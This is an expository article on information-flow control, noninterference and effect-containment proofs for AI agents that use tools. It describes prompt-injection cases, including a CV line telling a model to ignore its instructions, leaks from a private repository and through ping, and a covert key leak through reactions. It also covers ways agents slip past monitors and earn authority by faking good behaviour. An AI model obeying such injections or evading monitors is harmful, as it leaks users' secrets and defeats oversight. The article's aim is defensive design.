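# Information-flow control, noninterference and effect containment for AI agents

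## Agents, secrets, effects and labels

Information-flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where data goes after a program reads it. Such a system labels each piece of data, gives a matching label to whatever a program computes from it, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. Most of the theory dates from the 1970s, when the US military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Security researchers have recently taken it up again for AI agents, which may read private material and post in public within minutes.

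A designer can ask what such an agent may do and what each observer may learn. The first question leads to a bound on the agent's effects, the changes it makes outside itself, such as a file write, a message or a payment. The second leads to noninterference, the guarantee that what an observer sees never depends on secrets that observer may not see.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model by itself turns text into text. It becomes part of an agent when someone connects it to tools. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and many builders now share this definition. Given the user's request, the model produces either an answer or a request for an action, such as opening a file or searching a mailbox. The software around the model, often called the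 harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model sees on the next turn. The loop continues until it reaches a stopping condition. The accumulated text, called the model's context, works as short-term memory, so a file opened at the second step can still affect a message written at the twentieth.

To send an email, the model must produce a request, which the harness grants or refuses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, uses "action boundary" for the interfaces where such requests turn into file access, commands, network traffic or stored data. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforcing the rules at that boundary.

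The main reason for the distrust is prompt injection. Developers commonly paste their own instructions and outside content into a single prompt, so an attacker who controls some of the outside content can plant text that the model then obeys. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later read.

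Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with queries that keep commands and data in separate slots. A language model takes in both as a single run of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Training and careful marking of outside text do lower the odds of a successful attack. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of the company's prototypes, suggests as a rule of thumb for design that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do through a model's mistake or at an attacker's prompting.

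### Permission to read is only a gate

Suppose a small software firm has two competing clients, A and B. The firm runs an assistant that can read both clients' files and write to a public issue tracker, a website where anyone can report a bug and read the replies.

The familiar protection is access control. Someone decides which user or program may open which resource, and the system checks each request against that decision. All three of the assistant's permissions are sensible, since it needs the files to do the work and the tracker to answer bug reports. But when the assistant posts a comment, the system checks only whether it may post, not whether the text came from the file of A's that it opened a minute earlier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a "gate" because it allows or refuses each request but doesn't control what happens after access is granted.

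Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, already objected that most access control regulated immediate access to objects and ignored the paths information could take afterwards. Sandhu's 1993 survey, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates the problem with a three-user example. Tom lets Dick read a private file but denies Harry access. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which Dick owns, and lets Harry read it. The contents can leak even if Dick is loyal, because Harry can give him a Trojan horse, such as a working text editor that secretly copies whatever Dick opens into a file Harry can read. An agent that follows an injected instruction can leak data in the same way, without anyone having to write a malicious program.

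Researchers have demonstrated this on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In the attack, as Microsoft recounts it, a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. The agent handling the issue acts for a user who has access to both, so it reads the private repository and posts the contents as a public comment. In another case, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many network commands but ran the harmless-looking "ping" without it. An instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out in ping's address lookup. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks, including this one, and classifies them all as failures of information flow, usually alongside some other failure.

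Agents can also leak secrets without an attacker. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the security firm Glow found that coding agents had put private screenshots from more than 300 organisations into public repositories. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change in a private repository, so the agents uploaded the screenshots to a public one and linked to them. This let reviewers see the screenshots but also exposed them to everyone else. A filter for malicious prompts would not have prevented the leak, because no malicious prompt was involved.

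### Labels for two clients

A label on the firm's data can be just the set of clients whose confidential information the data may contain. With two clients, there are four such sets.

| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (the empty set) | a post on the public tracker | ∅, {A}, {B}, {A, B} |
| {A} | A's source code | {A}, {A, B} |
| {B} | B's contract | {B}, {A, B} |
| {A, B} | an internal comparison of the two clients' systems | {A, B} |

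Data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y, written x ⊑ y, when every client in x is also in y. For two clients A and B, this ordering forms a diamond with ∅ at the bottom, {A} and {B} in the middle, and {A, B} at the top. Data may stay at its current label or move up the diamond, but it may never move down or between {A} and {B}.

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes their join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. For sets of clients the join is the union:

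- {A} ⊔ ∅ = {A}. A reply based on A's source code and a public bug report is A's secret.
- {A} ⊔ {B} = {A, B}. A table comparing A's costs with B's belongs in neither client's folder.
- {A} ⊔ {A, B} = {A, B}. Adding more of A's data to that table changes nothing.

Copying a public bug report into A's folder is permitted, because ∅ ⊑ {A}. Pasting a line of A's source code into the tracker is forbidden, because {A} ⊑ ∅ is false. Emailing the same line to B is also forbidden, because {A} and {B} are incomparable, so neither may flow to the other.

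These labels are conservative because they record what the data may contain. A reply that says only "fixed, thanks" still carries {A} if the model had A's files in its context when it wrote the reply. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default for anything a model generates, where the output gets the join of all the input labels even though the result will often be stricter than necessary.

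### Denning's lattice

The diamond is a small lattice, the structure Denning proposed for security labels in general. Denning says that information flows from one class of data to another whenever data in the first affects the value of data in the second. Denning then derives four conditions, using short arguments from how programs behave.

The set of labels is finite and partially ordered, so data may always stay at its own label; if x may flow to y and y to z, then x may flow to z; and two different labels never permit flows in both directions, since one of them would then be redundant. There is a lowest label, used for constants and public facts, and any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join.

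The last condition, which governs the label of a computed result, matters most. Suppose a program computes c := a + b. When b is zero, this copies a into c, so allowing the sum where the copy is forbidden would be inconsistent. The label of the result must therefore be at or above the labels of both inputs. If a and b may each flow to c's label, a program could copy both to variables at that label and multiply the copies there, so the combination must be allowed as well. This means that anything computed from two public facts is also public, and the lattice cannot represent two facts that are sensitive only in combination.

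Because the ordering is transitive, any sequence of operations that each respect it also respects it as a whole, so a harness can check an agent's actions one at a time without analysing the whole plan. Some firms will want an exception to transitivity, such as allowing information to flow from secret to public only through a sanitising step. Sandhu notes that systems usually handle these exceptions outside the lattice.

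The number of possible labels doubles with each new client, but few are used. One military scheme in Sandhu's survey had four levels of secrecy and eight project categories, enough for 1,024 labels, and used 21.

### Reader lists run the other way

Many systems write a confidentiality label as a list of the people who may read the data. Suppose Alice works for client A, Bob works for client B, and Carol works for the firm on both accounts. Client A's files are labeled {Alice, Carol} and client B's are labeled {Bob, Carol}. A text that draws on both gets the join of the two labels. For reader lists the join is the intersection, so the text is labeled {Carol}, the only person who may read both sources.

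A larger reader list is therefore a less restrictive label. Data labelled {Alice, Bob} may go into a folder labelled {Alice}, since everyone who can open the folder already had permission to read the data. Moving data from {Alice} to {Alice, Bob} would let Bob read it without permission. In *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*, Montagu, Pierce and colleagues order these labels by reverse inclusion, with "everybody" at the bottom. In their model, anyone may remove readers from a list, but adding one requires special authority.

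In an email example from Microsoft, Alex's assistant reads a message from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. The assistant's reply is labeled with the people allowed to read both messages, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply.

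Reader lists can also make distinctions that the four client sets cannot. For example, a price list that both clients may see but the public may not has the reader list {Alice, Bob, Carol}, which no subset of {A, B} can express. The client sets are easier to follow, though, and in the two-client example a bigger set always means a stricter label.

### Rules for reading and writing

Labels need rules that a machine can apply. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer as subjects (running programs acting for users) and objects (files and other data), each with a classification and a set of need-to-know categories. Later authors restated the model in many ways. In Sandhu's compact version, with λ(s) for the label of a program and λ(o) for the label of a file, there are two rules for secrecy:

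- s may read o only if λ(o) ⊑ λ(s).
- s may write o only if λ(s) ⊑ λ(o).

People often shorten these to "no read up, no write down". If a program reads one file and writes another, the first file's label is below the program's, which is below the second file's, so the ordering allows the flow between the files. Denning points out that this holds however the program works inside, which is useful when the program is a language model. But Sandhu warns that a program can still signal to others indirectly, for example through how much memory it uses.

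An assistant running at {A} can read A's files and the tracker and write to A's folder, but it cannot post in public. At {A, B}, it can read everything but cannot write anywhere that either client or the public can see. At ∅, it can post freely because it has read no secrets. The rules also let it write to A's folder from ∅, so it can damage files it cannot read. For that reason, some systems allow a program to write only at its own label.

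The write rule does not apply to people. An officer with a secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because officers are trusted to leave the secrets out. The rule does apply to programs, because any of them might contain a Trojan horse. Although an agent can write memos as an officer does, it should be treated as a program because prompt injection could make it leak secrets.

Sandhu's basic version gives each program a fixed label. Denning also allows a label that depends on what the program has read so far, which suits agents better. Microsoft's prototype for GitHub's command-line agent keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything currently in the model's context. The prototype updates this label after each tool result and attaches it to each new tool call.

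### Integrity, the mirror image

The labels described so far specify who may learn something. An integrity label instead records how much to trust the data's source. Biba's model, set out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, reverses the secrecy rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. The report calls this the "dual" of the secrecy policy. It is meant to stop doubtful data from corrupting good data, either directly or through a program that has read it.

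Sandhu shows that the secrecy and integrity models are mathematically equivalent. If trusted data is at the bottom of the ordering and untrusted data at the top, Biba's rules become the secrecy rules. Kolluri and colleagues use this ordering for agents, with trusted ⊑ untrusted and untrusted as the join of the two. Secrecy and integrity must still have separate labels, because if one label served both purposes, the two sets of rules would let a program read and write only at its own label.

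Biba's report also describes a version in which a program's integrity drops to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read. Biba calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program can lose the right to modify objects it needs and can regain it only by restarting. Agents with a context label have the same problem.

In the two-client example, each item can be given a pair of labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. The tracker, where anyone can post, is (∅, untrusted), and A's files are ({A}, trusted). The assistant starts a session at (∅, trusted). It opens a bug report in which a stranger tells it to quote A's configuration file in its reply and then delete A's backups. Reading the report changes the context's label to (∅, untrusted), and opening the configuration file changes it to ({A}, untrusted). The reply fails the secrecy check, because {A} may not flow to ∅. The deletion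 passes the secrecy check, because the backups are A's data and {A} ⊑ {A}. Only the integrity check stops the deletion, because an untrusted context may not change trusted files.

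## Stating secrecy as noninterference

The label checks in the bug-report example stop two particular actions. To judge whether such checks are good enough, the firm has to say what they should achieve without mentioning the checks. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that early models of computer security mostly defined security through a mechanism, access control, so a designer could follow the letter of the rules and still build an obviously insecure system. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, describes only the result, so any mechanism that produces that result is acceptable.

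### The original definition

Goguen and Meseguer treated a computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state, takes one action at a time and returns an output for each. Every action belongs to a domain, such as a user or a clearance level, and the policy lists which domains may affect which others. In Rushby's notation, purge(α, v) is what remains of a sequence of actions α after deleting every action from a domain that may not affect v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every later action a by v,

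output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after α. Rushby describes a as an experiment in which v does something, looks at the result and tries to work out what happened earlier. Suppose Carol edits three of client A's files, and Bob, who works for client B, then opens the tracker. Bob must see the same page he would have seen without Carol's edits.

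Nobody can try every sequence of actions, but an "unwinding theorem" reduces the definition to conditions on single steps. The person proving security first groups together the states that look alike to each observer. Three conditions are then enough:

- If two states look alike to an observer, any action by that observer gives the same output in both.
- If the same action runs in two states that look alike, the resulting states look alike too.
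- An action from a domain that may not affect the observer leads to a state that looks like the one before it.

Induction on the length of the sequence extends these conditions to whole runs.

The 1982 definition doesn't protect secrets that the machine already holds, because it compares a run with and without certain actions, and both versions start in the same state. This matters for agents because Client A's files exist before the assistant's session begins. Later definitions therefore compare two runs whose inputs may differ, and count stored files among the inputs. They require that if the inputs an observer is allowed to see are the same in both runs, the outputs the observer sees are also the same.

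### Observers in the two-client example

An observer at level n can see an item if its label x satisfies x ⊑ n. Two states are n-indistinguishable, written ~ₙ, if they agree on everything visible at n. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In LLMbda, any two values hidden from the observer are indistinguishable. Two conversations between the agent and the model are indistinguishable if they are identical or if both are hidden from the observer.

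Noninterference at level n means that n-indistinguishable inputs always lead to n-indistinguishable outputs. A system satisfies noninterference if this holds at every level, and the firm has four.

| Observer level | Example | May differ between the runs | Must come out the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | a stranger reading the tracker | both clients' files | the tracker |
| {A} | Alice | B's files and joint files | the tracker and A's folder |
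| {B} | Bob | A's files and joint files | the tracker and B's folder |
| {A, B} | Carol | nothing | everything |

Carol may see all the files, so her row doesn't limit what the assistant may tell her. The rows for Alice and Bob matter even if the tracker leaks nothing. For example, an assistant that copies B's prices into A's folder passes at ∅, because the tracker never changes, but fails at {A}.

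The bug report is public, so it is the same in both runs. The definition covers every possible report, including one with an injected instruction, so there is no need to define what makes a prompt malicious. If some report can make the assistant quote A's configuration file, then two different files will produce two different comments and noninterference fails.

Noninterference also permits more than the label checks do. Once A's files are in the context, the label checks block even a reply of "fixed, thanks". Noninterference still holds if the assistant would post those words whatever the files contain.

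### Whether silence counts as an observation

An agent's run may loop forever, crash or stop at a refused action, and an observer may learn something from the lack of output. Sterling and Harper (2022) note in *Sheaf semantics of termination-insensitive noninterference* that much depends on what counts as an observation. Termination-sensitive noninterference treats a failure to finish as an observation, while the termination-insensitive version compares only runs that finish.

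Most tools enforce only the weaker guarantee because they cannot determine which loops will end. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, give two loops that depend on a secret number h. One does nothing while h is above zero, so it finishes only if h starts at zero or less. The other subtracts 1 from h on each pass, so it always finishes and reveals nothing. A typical analysis has to accept both or reject both, and rejecting both would rule out every loop that depends on a secret.

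One likely reason an agent's run doesn't finish is that the security system stops it. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) counts a run that halts at a failed label check as unfinished, and accepts the resulting one-bit leak. Suppose the assistant posts the comment "ready" unless A's contract has a penalty clause, in which case it attempts something forbidden and the harness stops it. An observer can infer the clause from the missing comment. Termination-insensitive noninterference still holds, because only the run without the clause finishes.

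The one-bit figure is right only if the program publishes nothing until it ends. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that publishes each number as it counts up and hangs when it reaches the secret. The last number published is the secret, yet the standard tools accept the program. For programs that publish output as they run, Askarov and colleagues compare the public outputs one by one. A second run with a different secret must either produce the same outputs or hang partway through them.

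They also prove that an attacker who watches one run can learn the secret little faster than by counting up to it. A program that satisfies their definition cannot reliably reveal its secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. If all secrets are equally likely, watching a polynomial number of outputs gives only a negligible advantage in guessing. This protects a random 128-bit key, since counting up to it could take 2¹²⁸ comments, but not a notice period of 1 to 30 days, which can be revealed in at most 30 comments.

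Ignoring unfinished runs also means checking each observer level separately. Suppose the assistant posts "busy quarter" if both clients have renewed their contracts, posts "quiet quarter" if neither has, and hangs if only one has. Alice knows whether A has renewed. If it has, the assistant either posts "busy quarter" or hangs, so no two finished runs differ. If it hasn't, the assistant either posts "quiet quarter" or hangs. The definition holds at {A}, and for the same reason at {B}, but it fails at ∅, where a stranger may see either comment. If every run finished, the checks at {A} and {B} would guarantee the one at ∅, because one could change A's files and then B's, and neither change would alter the comment.

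### Secrecy or integrity

The same definition works for integrity labels. If only untrusted inputs differ between two runs, the trusted outputs must be the same. For example, if a stranger rewrites the bug report, A's backups must stay the same. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes integrity labels that list everyone who may have written to the data. The join of two such lists is their union, whereas the join of two reader lists is their intersection.

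Neither guarantee implies the other, so a firm that wants both must state both. The deletion in the bug-report example breaks only integrity, and an assistant that publishes A's source code by mistake breaks only secrecy.

Integrity noninterference is often too strict, because it would stop the assistant from changing A's trusted code in response to a stranger's bug report. LLMbda therefore lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted, and Garby and colleagues prove that this cannot weaken the secrecy guarantee.

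### Comparing random outputs

A language model usually samples its output, so the assistant may write two different comments from the same files. Even a harmless assistant would therefore fail a test that requires identical outputs. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal analysis by treating the model as a deterministic function.

One alternative, requiring only that the same outputs be possible under every secret, is too weak. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon discuss a program that outputs either a secret number between 0 and 100 or a random number from the same range. Every number is possible whatever the secret is, but the secret is more likely than any other number. If the program chooses between the two by tossing a coin, the secret appears just over half the time and each other number about once in 200 runs.

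Probabilistic noninterference compares the probabilities of final states. Garby and colleagues group the final states that look alike to an observer, add up the probabilities in each group and require the totals to match.

Suppose the assistant posts "ready" with probability 0.7 if A's contract has a penalty clause and 0.5 if it doesn't. Otherwise it posts "waiting". The statistical distance between the two behaviours, μ and ν, is half the sum of the differences over all visible outcomes q:

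Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| = ½(|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2

An observer who starts with even odds does best to guess "clause" after seeing "ready" and "no clause" after "waiting". The guess is right with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for someone who sees nothing. In general, the best guess is right with probability ½ + Δ/2.

An observer who is right only 60% of the time after one comment can become much more accurate by reading more of them. After 100 independent comments about the same contract, an observer who guesses "clause" whenever more than 60 of them say "ready" will be right about 98% of the time.

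### Random outputs and unfinished runs together

Agents sample their outputs and sometimes fail to finish, so Garby and colleagues define termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) to allow for both. TIPNI describes an agent's behaviour as a subdistribution, meaning that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the run never finishes.

They first tried comparing the probabilities among finished runs only, which they call "obvious but incorrect". A program adapted from an example by Hunt and colleagues shows the problem. The assistant tosses a coin to choose between the comments "yes" and "no". It then looks at A's contract and posts the comment if it gives the right answer about the penalty clause. Otherwise, the assistant hangs.

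| A's contract | "yes" | "no" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty clause | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No penalty clause | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin alone picks the comment. The contract affects only whether the run finishes, which a termination-insensitive definition is meant to allow. But among finished runs, the probability of "yes" is 1 if the contract has the clause and 0 if it doesn't, so the attempted definition rejects the program. This makes it too strict for any system that allows secret-dependent loops. The example also shows how much such systems can leak, since anyone who sees a comment learns for certain whether the contract has the clause.

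TIPNI replaces equality with compatibility. Two subdistributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third, ω, that is at least as large as both for every outcome:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

A program satisfies TIPNI at level m if any two m-indistinguishable starting points give compatible subdistributions over what an observer at m can see. Compatible means, roughly, that the two subdistributions could become equal if more of the runs finished.

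The smallest possible ω assigns each outcome the larger of its probabilities under μ and ν, so μ and ν are compatible exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1. The coin-tossing program passes because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while the "ready" example fails because 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

TIPNI agrees with the simpler definitions where they apply. For a deterministic model, TIPNI reduces to ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference. If every run finishes, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so ω cannot be larger than either and the two must be equal. Garby and colleagues derived the definition from a general method by Hunt and colleagues, then found that *Non-termination and secure information flow* (Smith and Alpízar, 2011) had proposed essentially the same property for programs that make random choices.

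Proving that a program satisfies TIPNI requires finding a suitable ω. Smith and Alpízar get it by "stripping" the program, or deleting every command that works with secrets. The stripped program behaves the same whatever the secret is and finishes at least as often as the original, so its output probabilities can serve as ω. Alpízar's 2011 dissertation, *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation*, develops the technique for several kinds of language.

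Before an LLMbda program runs, it cannot be stripped of everything the observer cannot see, because the model may write new code during the run. Garby and colleagues instead define a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label rises beyond what the observer can see. They prove in Lean, a proof checker, that every LLMbda program without deliberate relabelling satisfies TIPNI at every level.

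### How much unfinished runs can leak

Write div(μ) for the probability that a run never finishes. Garby and colleagues prove that if μ and ν are compatible, then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

The proof uses the identity |x − y| = 2 max(x, y) − x − y, which holds for any two numbers. Applying it to the two probabilities of each outcome, summing over all outcomes and halving shows that Δ is the sum of the larger probabilities minus the average probability of finishing. Compatibility keeps that sum at or below 1, so Δ is at most the average probability of not finishing.

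Suppose 2% of runs never finish under one secret and 6% under the other. The bound is then 4%, and some programs reach it:

| A's contract | "ready" | "waiting" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty clause | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| No penalty clause | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The larger probabilities, 0.70 and 0.30, add up to 1, so the two behaviours are compatible. Their distance is ½(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.04. An observer who starts with even odds and tosses a coin when no comment appears guesses right 52% of the time.

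Δ leaves out what the observer can learn from silence. If the assistant normally replies within a minute, the observer can reasonably treat a day without a reply as an unfinished run. Counting "never finishes" as an outcome raises the distance in this example to 0.06 and the chance that the best guess is right to 53%. For compatible behaviours, this distance is at most the higher of the two non-finishing rates.

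The difference can be much bigger. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023) describes a program that always returns 0 on one input. On another, it returns 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise never finishes. The two behaviours are compatible, and Δ is 0.495, but the distance is 0.99 for an observer who can detect that the program will never finish.

A low rate of unfinished runs does not by itself prove that the leak is small. The assistant that posts "ready" with probability 0.7 or 0.5 always finishes, so the formula would give a bound of zero, but the actual distance is 0.2. The bound doesn't apply because the two behaviours are incompatible. The firm must establish TIPNI before it can use failure rates to estimate the remaining leak. It must also count repeated attempts. Garby and colleagues warn that if a retry loop runs outside the part of the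 system that tracks labels, an attacker can extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee than noninterference for FIDES, their system for controlling information flow in agents. This guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that a run copies but not what the agent's choice of actions reveals.

Explicit secrecy requires each path that a run can follow to satisfy noninterference on its own. If g is the function that describes a path's effect on the stored data, then whenever two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, look alike to a public observer, g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look alike. The definition ignores any information revealed by which path the agent takes.

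The definitions give different verdicts on some simple assistants.

| What the assistant does | Noninterference | Termination-insensitive noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always posts "fixed, thanks" | holds | holds | holds |
| Copies a line of A's contract to the tracker | fails | fails | fails |
| Posts "ready" if the contract has a penalty clause, "waiting" if not | fails | fails | holds |
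| Posts "ready" if the contract has a penalty clause, hangs if not | fails | holds | holds |

In the third row, each path posts a fixed word, either "ready" or "waiting". The secret contents of the contract affect only which path runs. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because they consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents. They think that once an agent has used a tool that may read secrets, noninterference would essentially forbid it from using any tool that may write public data. They also expect the choice of tool calls to reveal only limited information. Explicit secrecy has precedents in web browsers and in TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones.

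Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can be made efficient. An injected instruction could tell the assistant to go through a 128-bit key and add a thumbs-up to a public issue for each 1 and a thumbs-down for each 0. None of these actions copies any part of the key, so explicit secrecy holds, but a stranger can read the key from the 128 reactions. FIDES has a separate integrity check that can block the instruction because it comes from an untrusted source. That check would let the same choices through if they resulted from a trusted instruction or the assistant's own mistake.

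## Stating and proving a bound on effects

Suppose the firm's assistant deletes client A's backups at the start of every session. The deletion doesn't depend on any secret or on a stranger's bug report. The assistant can therefore satisfy noninterference for both secrecy and integrity, because both definitions compare two runs and the backups disappear in both.

Containment forbids the deletion directly. The firm fixes a set K of permitted effects, called the effect ceiling, and requires Effects(π) ⊆ K for every run π, where Effects(π) is the set of effects the run produces. K might include adding files to A's and B's folders and posting comments on the tracker, but not deleting files. A single deletion in any run then breaks the guarantee, whether it came from an injected instruction, a mistake by the model or a careless request by the firm's staff.

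### From realised effects to the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* for agents that change after a user authorises them. Such an agent may save instructions to its memory, install a tool or pass work to another agent, all while using permission the user gave to an earlier version of it. Their model defines each effect by its type, such as adding a file, and the resources it touches, such as a path. A monitor, a program outside the agent, checks each action before it runs. The proof relates four sets of effects.

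| Set | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eff(S, a), realised effects | what action a really does when the system is in state S | one comment on issue 14 |
| Req(a), requested effects | what the monitor takes the action to be asking for | any comment on issue 14 |
| P, active authority | what the agent may do at the moment | comments on any issue |
| K, effect ceiling | the most that the grant can ever permit | comments on any issue and new files in either client's folder |

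Each set lies within the next:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ K

The monitor enforces Req(a) ⊆ P by refusing any action that fails the test. It enforces P ⊆ K whenever the active authority changes, by keeping only the part of the proposed authority that lies inside the ceiling:

P = P_proposed ∩ K

If a proposal covers comments, new files for A and the deletion of A's backups, the monitor drops the deletion and activates the rest. The agent can give up authority at any time, but only a new grant from the user can replace K.

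Zhang and Zhang show that no change to the agent can take its effects outside the ceilings that users have issued, a result they call non-amplification. The proof is by induction on the actions the monitor admits. Before the first action there are no effects, and each action adds only Eff(S, a), which the chain places inside a ceiling. The monitor may also try to judge whether an action serves the user's goal, but errors in that judgement do not weaken the bound.

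The theorem does not cover confidentiality. Zhang and Zhang note that separate permitted effects can together disclose a secret, so a firm that wants secrecy needs labels as well.

### The premises of the theorem

The chain covers only actions that reach the monitor, so the theorem assumes that every effect passes through it, a property called complete mediation. Designers can easily overestimate how much their systems mediate. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, first reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. Its author withdrew that claim after a new count on a running machine found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. Configuration errors can also break the assumption. According to Cybersecurity360's *Claude raggiunge sistemi reali*, Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems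 during security exercises because someone had left the test environments connected to the network.

The theorem also needs sound requests, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), meaning that the monitor's description of an action must cover everything the action will do. Zhang and Zhang show how a violation of this premise can break the bound, using a coding agent that may edit source files and run tests. The agent's harness loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests with their output directed to that service. The monitor receives a request for a local test run and correctly admits it, but the run sends data to an outside server. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so the number of forbidden effects has no limit. Making the other premises stricter would not help, because the monitor is applying the right rule to an outdated description of the system.

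When an agent delegates work, the second agent's authority must lie within both the first agent's authority and what the subtask needs. Zhang and Zhang call this attenuating delegation. If every delegation in a finite chain follows this rule, the last agent stays under the ceiling the user set for the first. The monitor must also allow an action only if a single grant covers it. Suppose one grant lets the assistant delete files in a scratch folder and another lets it add files to A's folder. A monitor that pooled the two could let the assistant delete files in A's folder.

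Finally, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor, its stored grants or its log. A firm will sometimes need to update them, but it must do so through a route that the agent's ordinary permissions don't cover.

These premises are all claims about software and configuration, not about the model's training or intentions, and engineers can inspect them. But Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model and have not measured how often real products meet the premises.

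They add a separate safeguard for changes that leave the effects the same, because the user agreed to a particular agent as well as to a set of effects. Each grant lists the kinds of change it may survive. If the firm switches its assistant to another company's model and the list doesn't allow that, the monitor suspends the grant, even though the new model can't do anything the old one couldn't.

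### Authority earned through good behaviour

Many schemes for governing agents start them with little authority and grant more as they prove reliable. The firm might let its assistant only comment at first. After fifty comments without a complaint, the assistant may add files to A's folder, and after a clean set of test results, it may add files to B's.

A hijacked assistant can write fifty polite comments, and if it runs the tests itself, it can probably produce clean results too. It then holds everything in K, so the firm can't promise a tighter bound than K against an attacker, however little authority the assistant has today.

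Zhang and Zhang make this precise with a closure. They start with the agent's initial authority, add any authority the agent could earn through some behaviour permitted so far, and repeat until nothing new appears. One possible behaviour is enough to add authority, even if no well-behaved agent would choose it. If the agent can earn every level in this way, the closure reaches the ceiling, and the analysis cannot certify a smaller bound.

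If B's folder also requires Carol's signature, the closure stops at comments and A's folder, because the assistant can't produce the signature. The firm then has a tighter bound until Carol signs. Every route to the extra authority must depend on something outside the agent's reach, such as an independent audit, a person's approval or a calendar date. Approval works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and looked less closely as the prompts accumulated.

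Evidence from the agent itself is still useful for deciding how much of K to enable. It can keep an unreliable agent away from permissions it would misuse by accident, and if someone forges the evidence, the damage stays within K. But some schemes remove the last limit once an agent has performed well for long enough. If the agent can reach that unlimited stage through its own conduct, the scheme guarantees no more than that stage does.

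The initial grant needs the same protection. *PACE* (2026), which enforces permissions on agents that use tools, has software derive the agent's permissions only from the user's authenticated request. Text that the model writes cannot create or widen a permission.

### A proof that covers every possible model

Zhang and Zhang describe what a monitor must do but do not show that a real program does it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a method for proving this about the harness, assuming nothing about the model except its output type.

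The harness is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and declares the call to the model as a method with no body. The checker has no code to analyze for that method, so it must allow for every value of the declared return type, Action. Specialists call this "havoc" semantics, and they call the method that stands in for the model an oracle. If the firm's assistant can return three kinds of action (add a file, post a comment or stop), the proof must cover every file path, every text and every order of requests.

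The harness responds to each action with a boundary event, which is either an effect, such as a new file at a given path, or a no-effect event that marks a refusal. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines whether the event e is acceptable, given the state s before the step, the action a and the state s′ afterwards. The firm's policy could require every new file to be in one of the two client folders. The assistant may still ask to put a file elsewhere, and the harness complies with the policy by producing a no-effect event.

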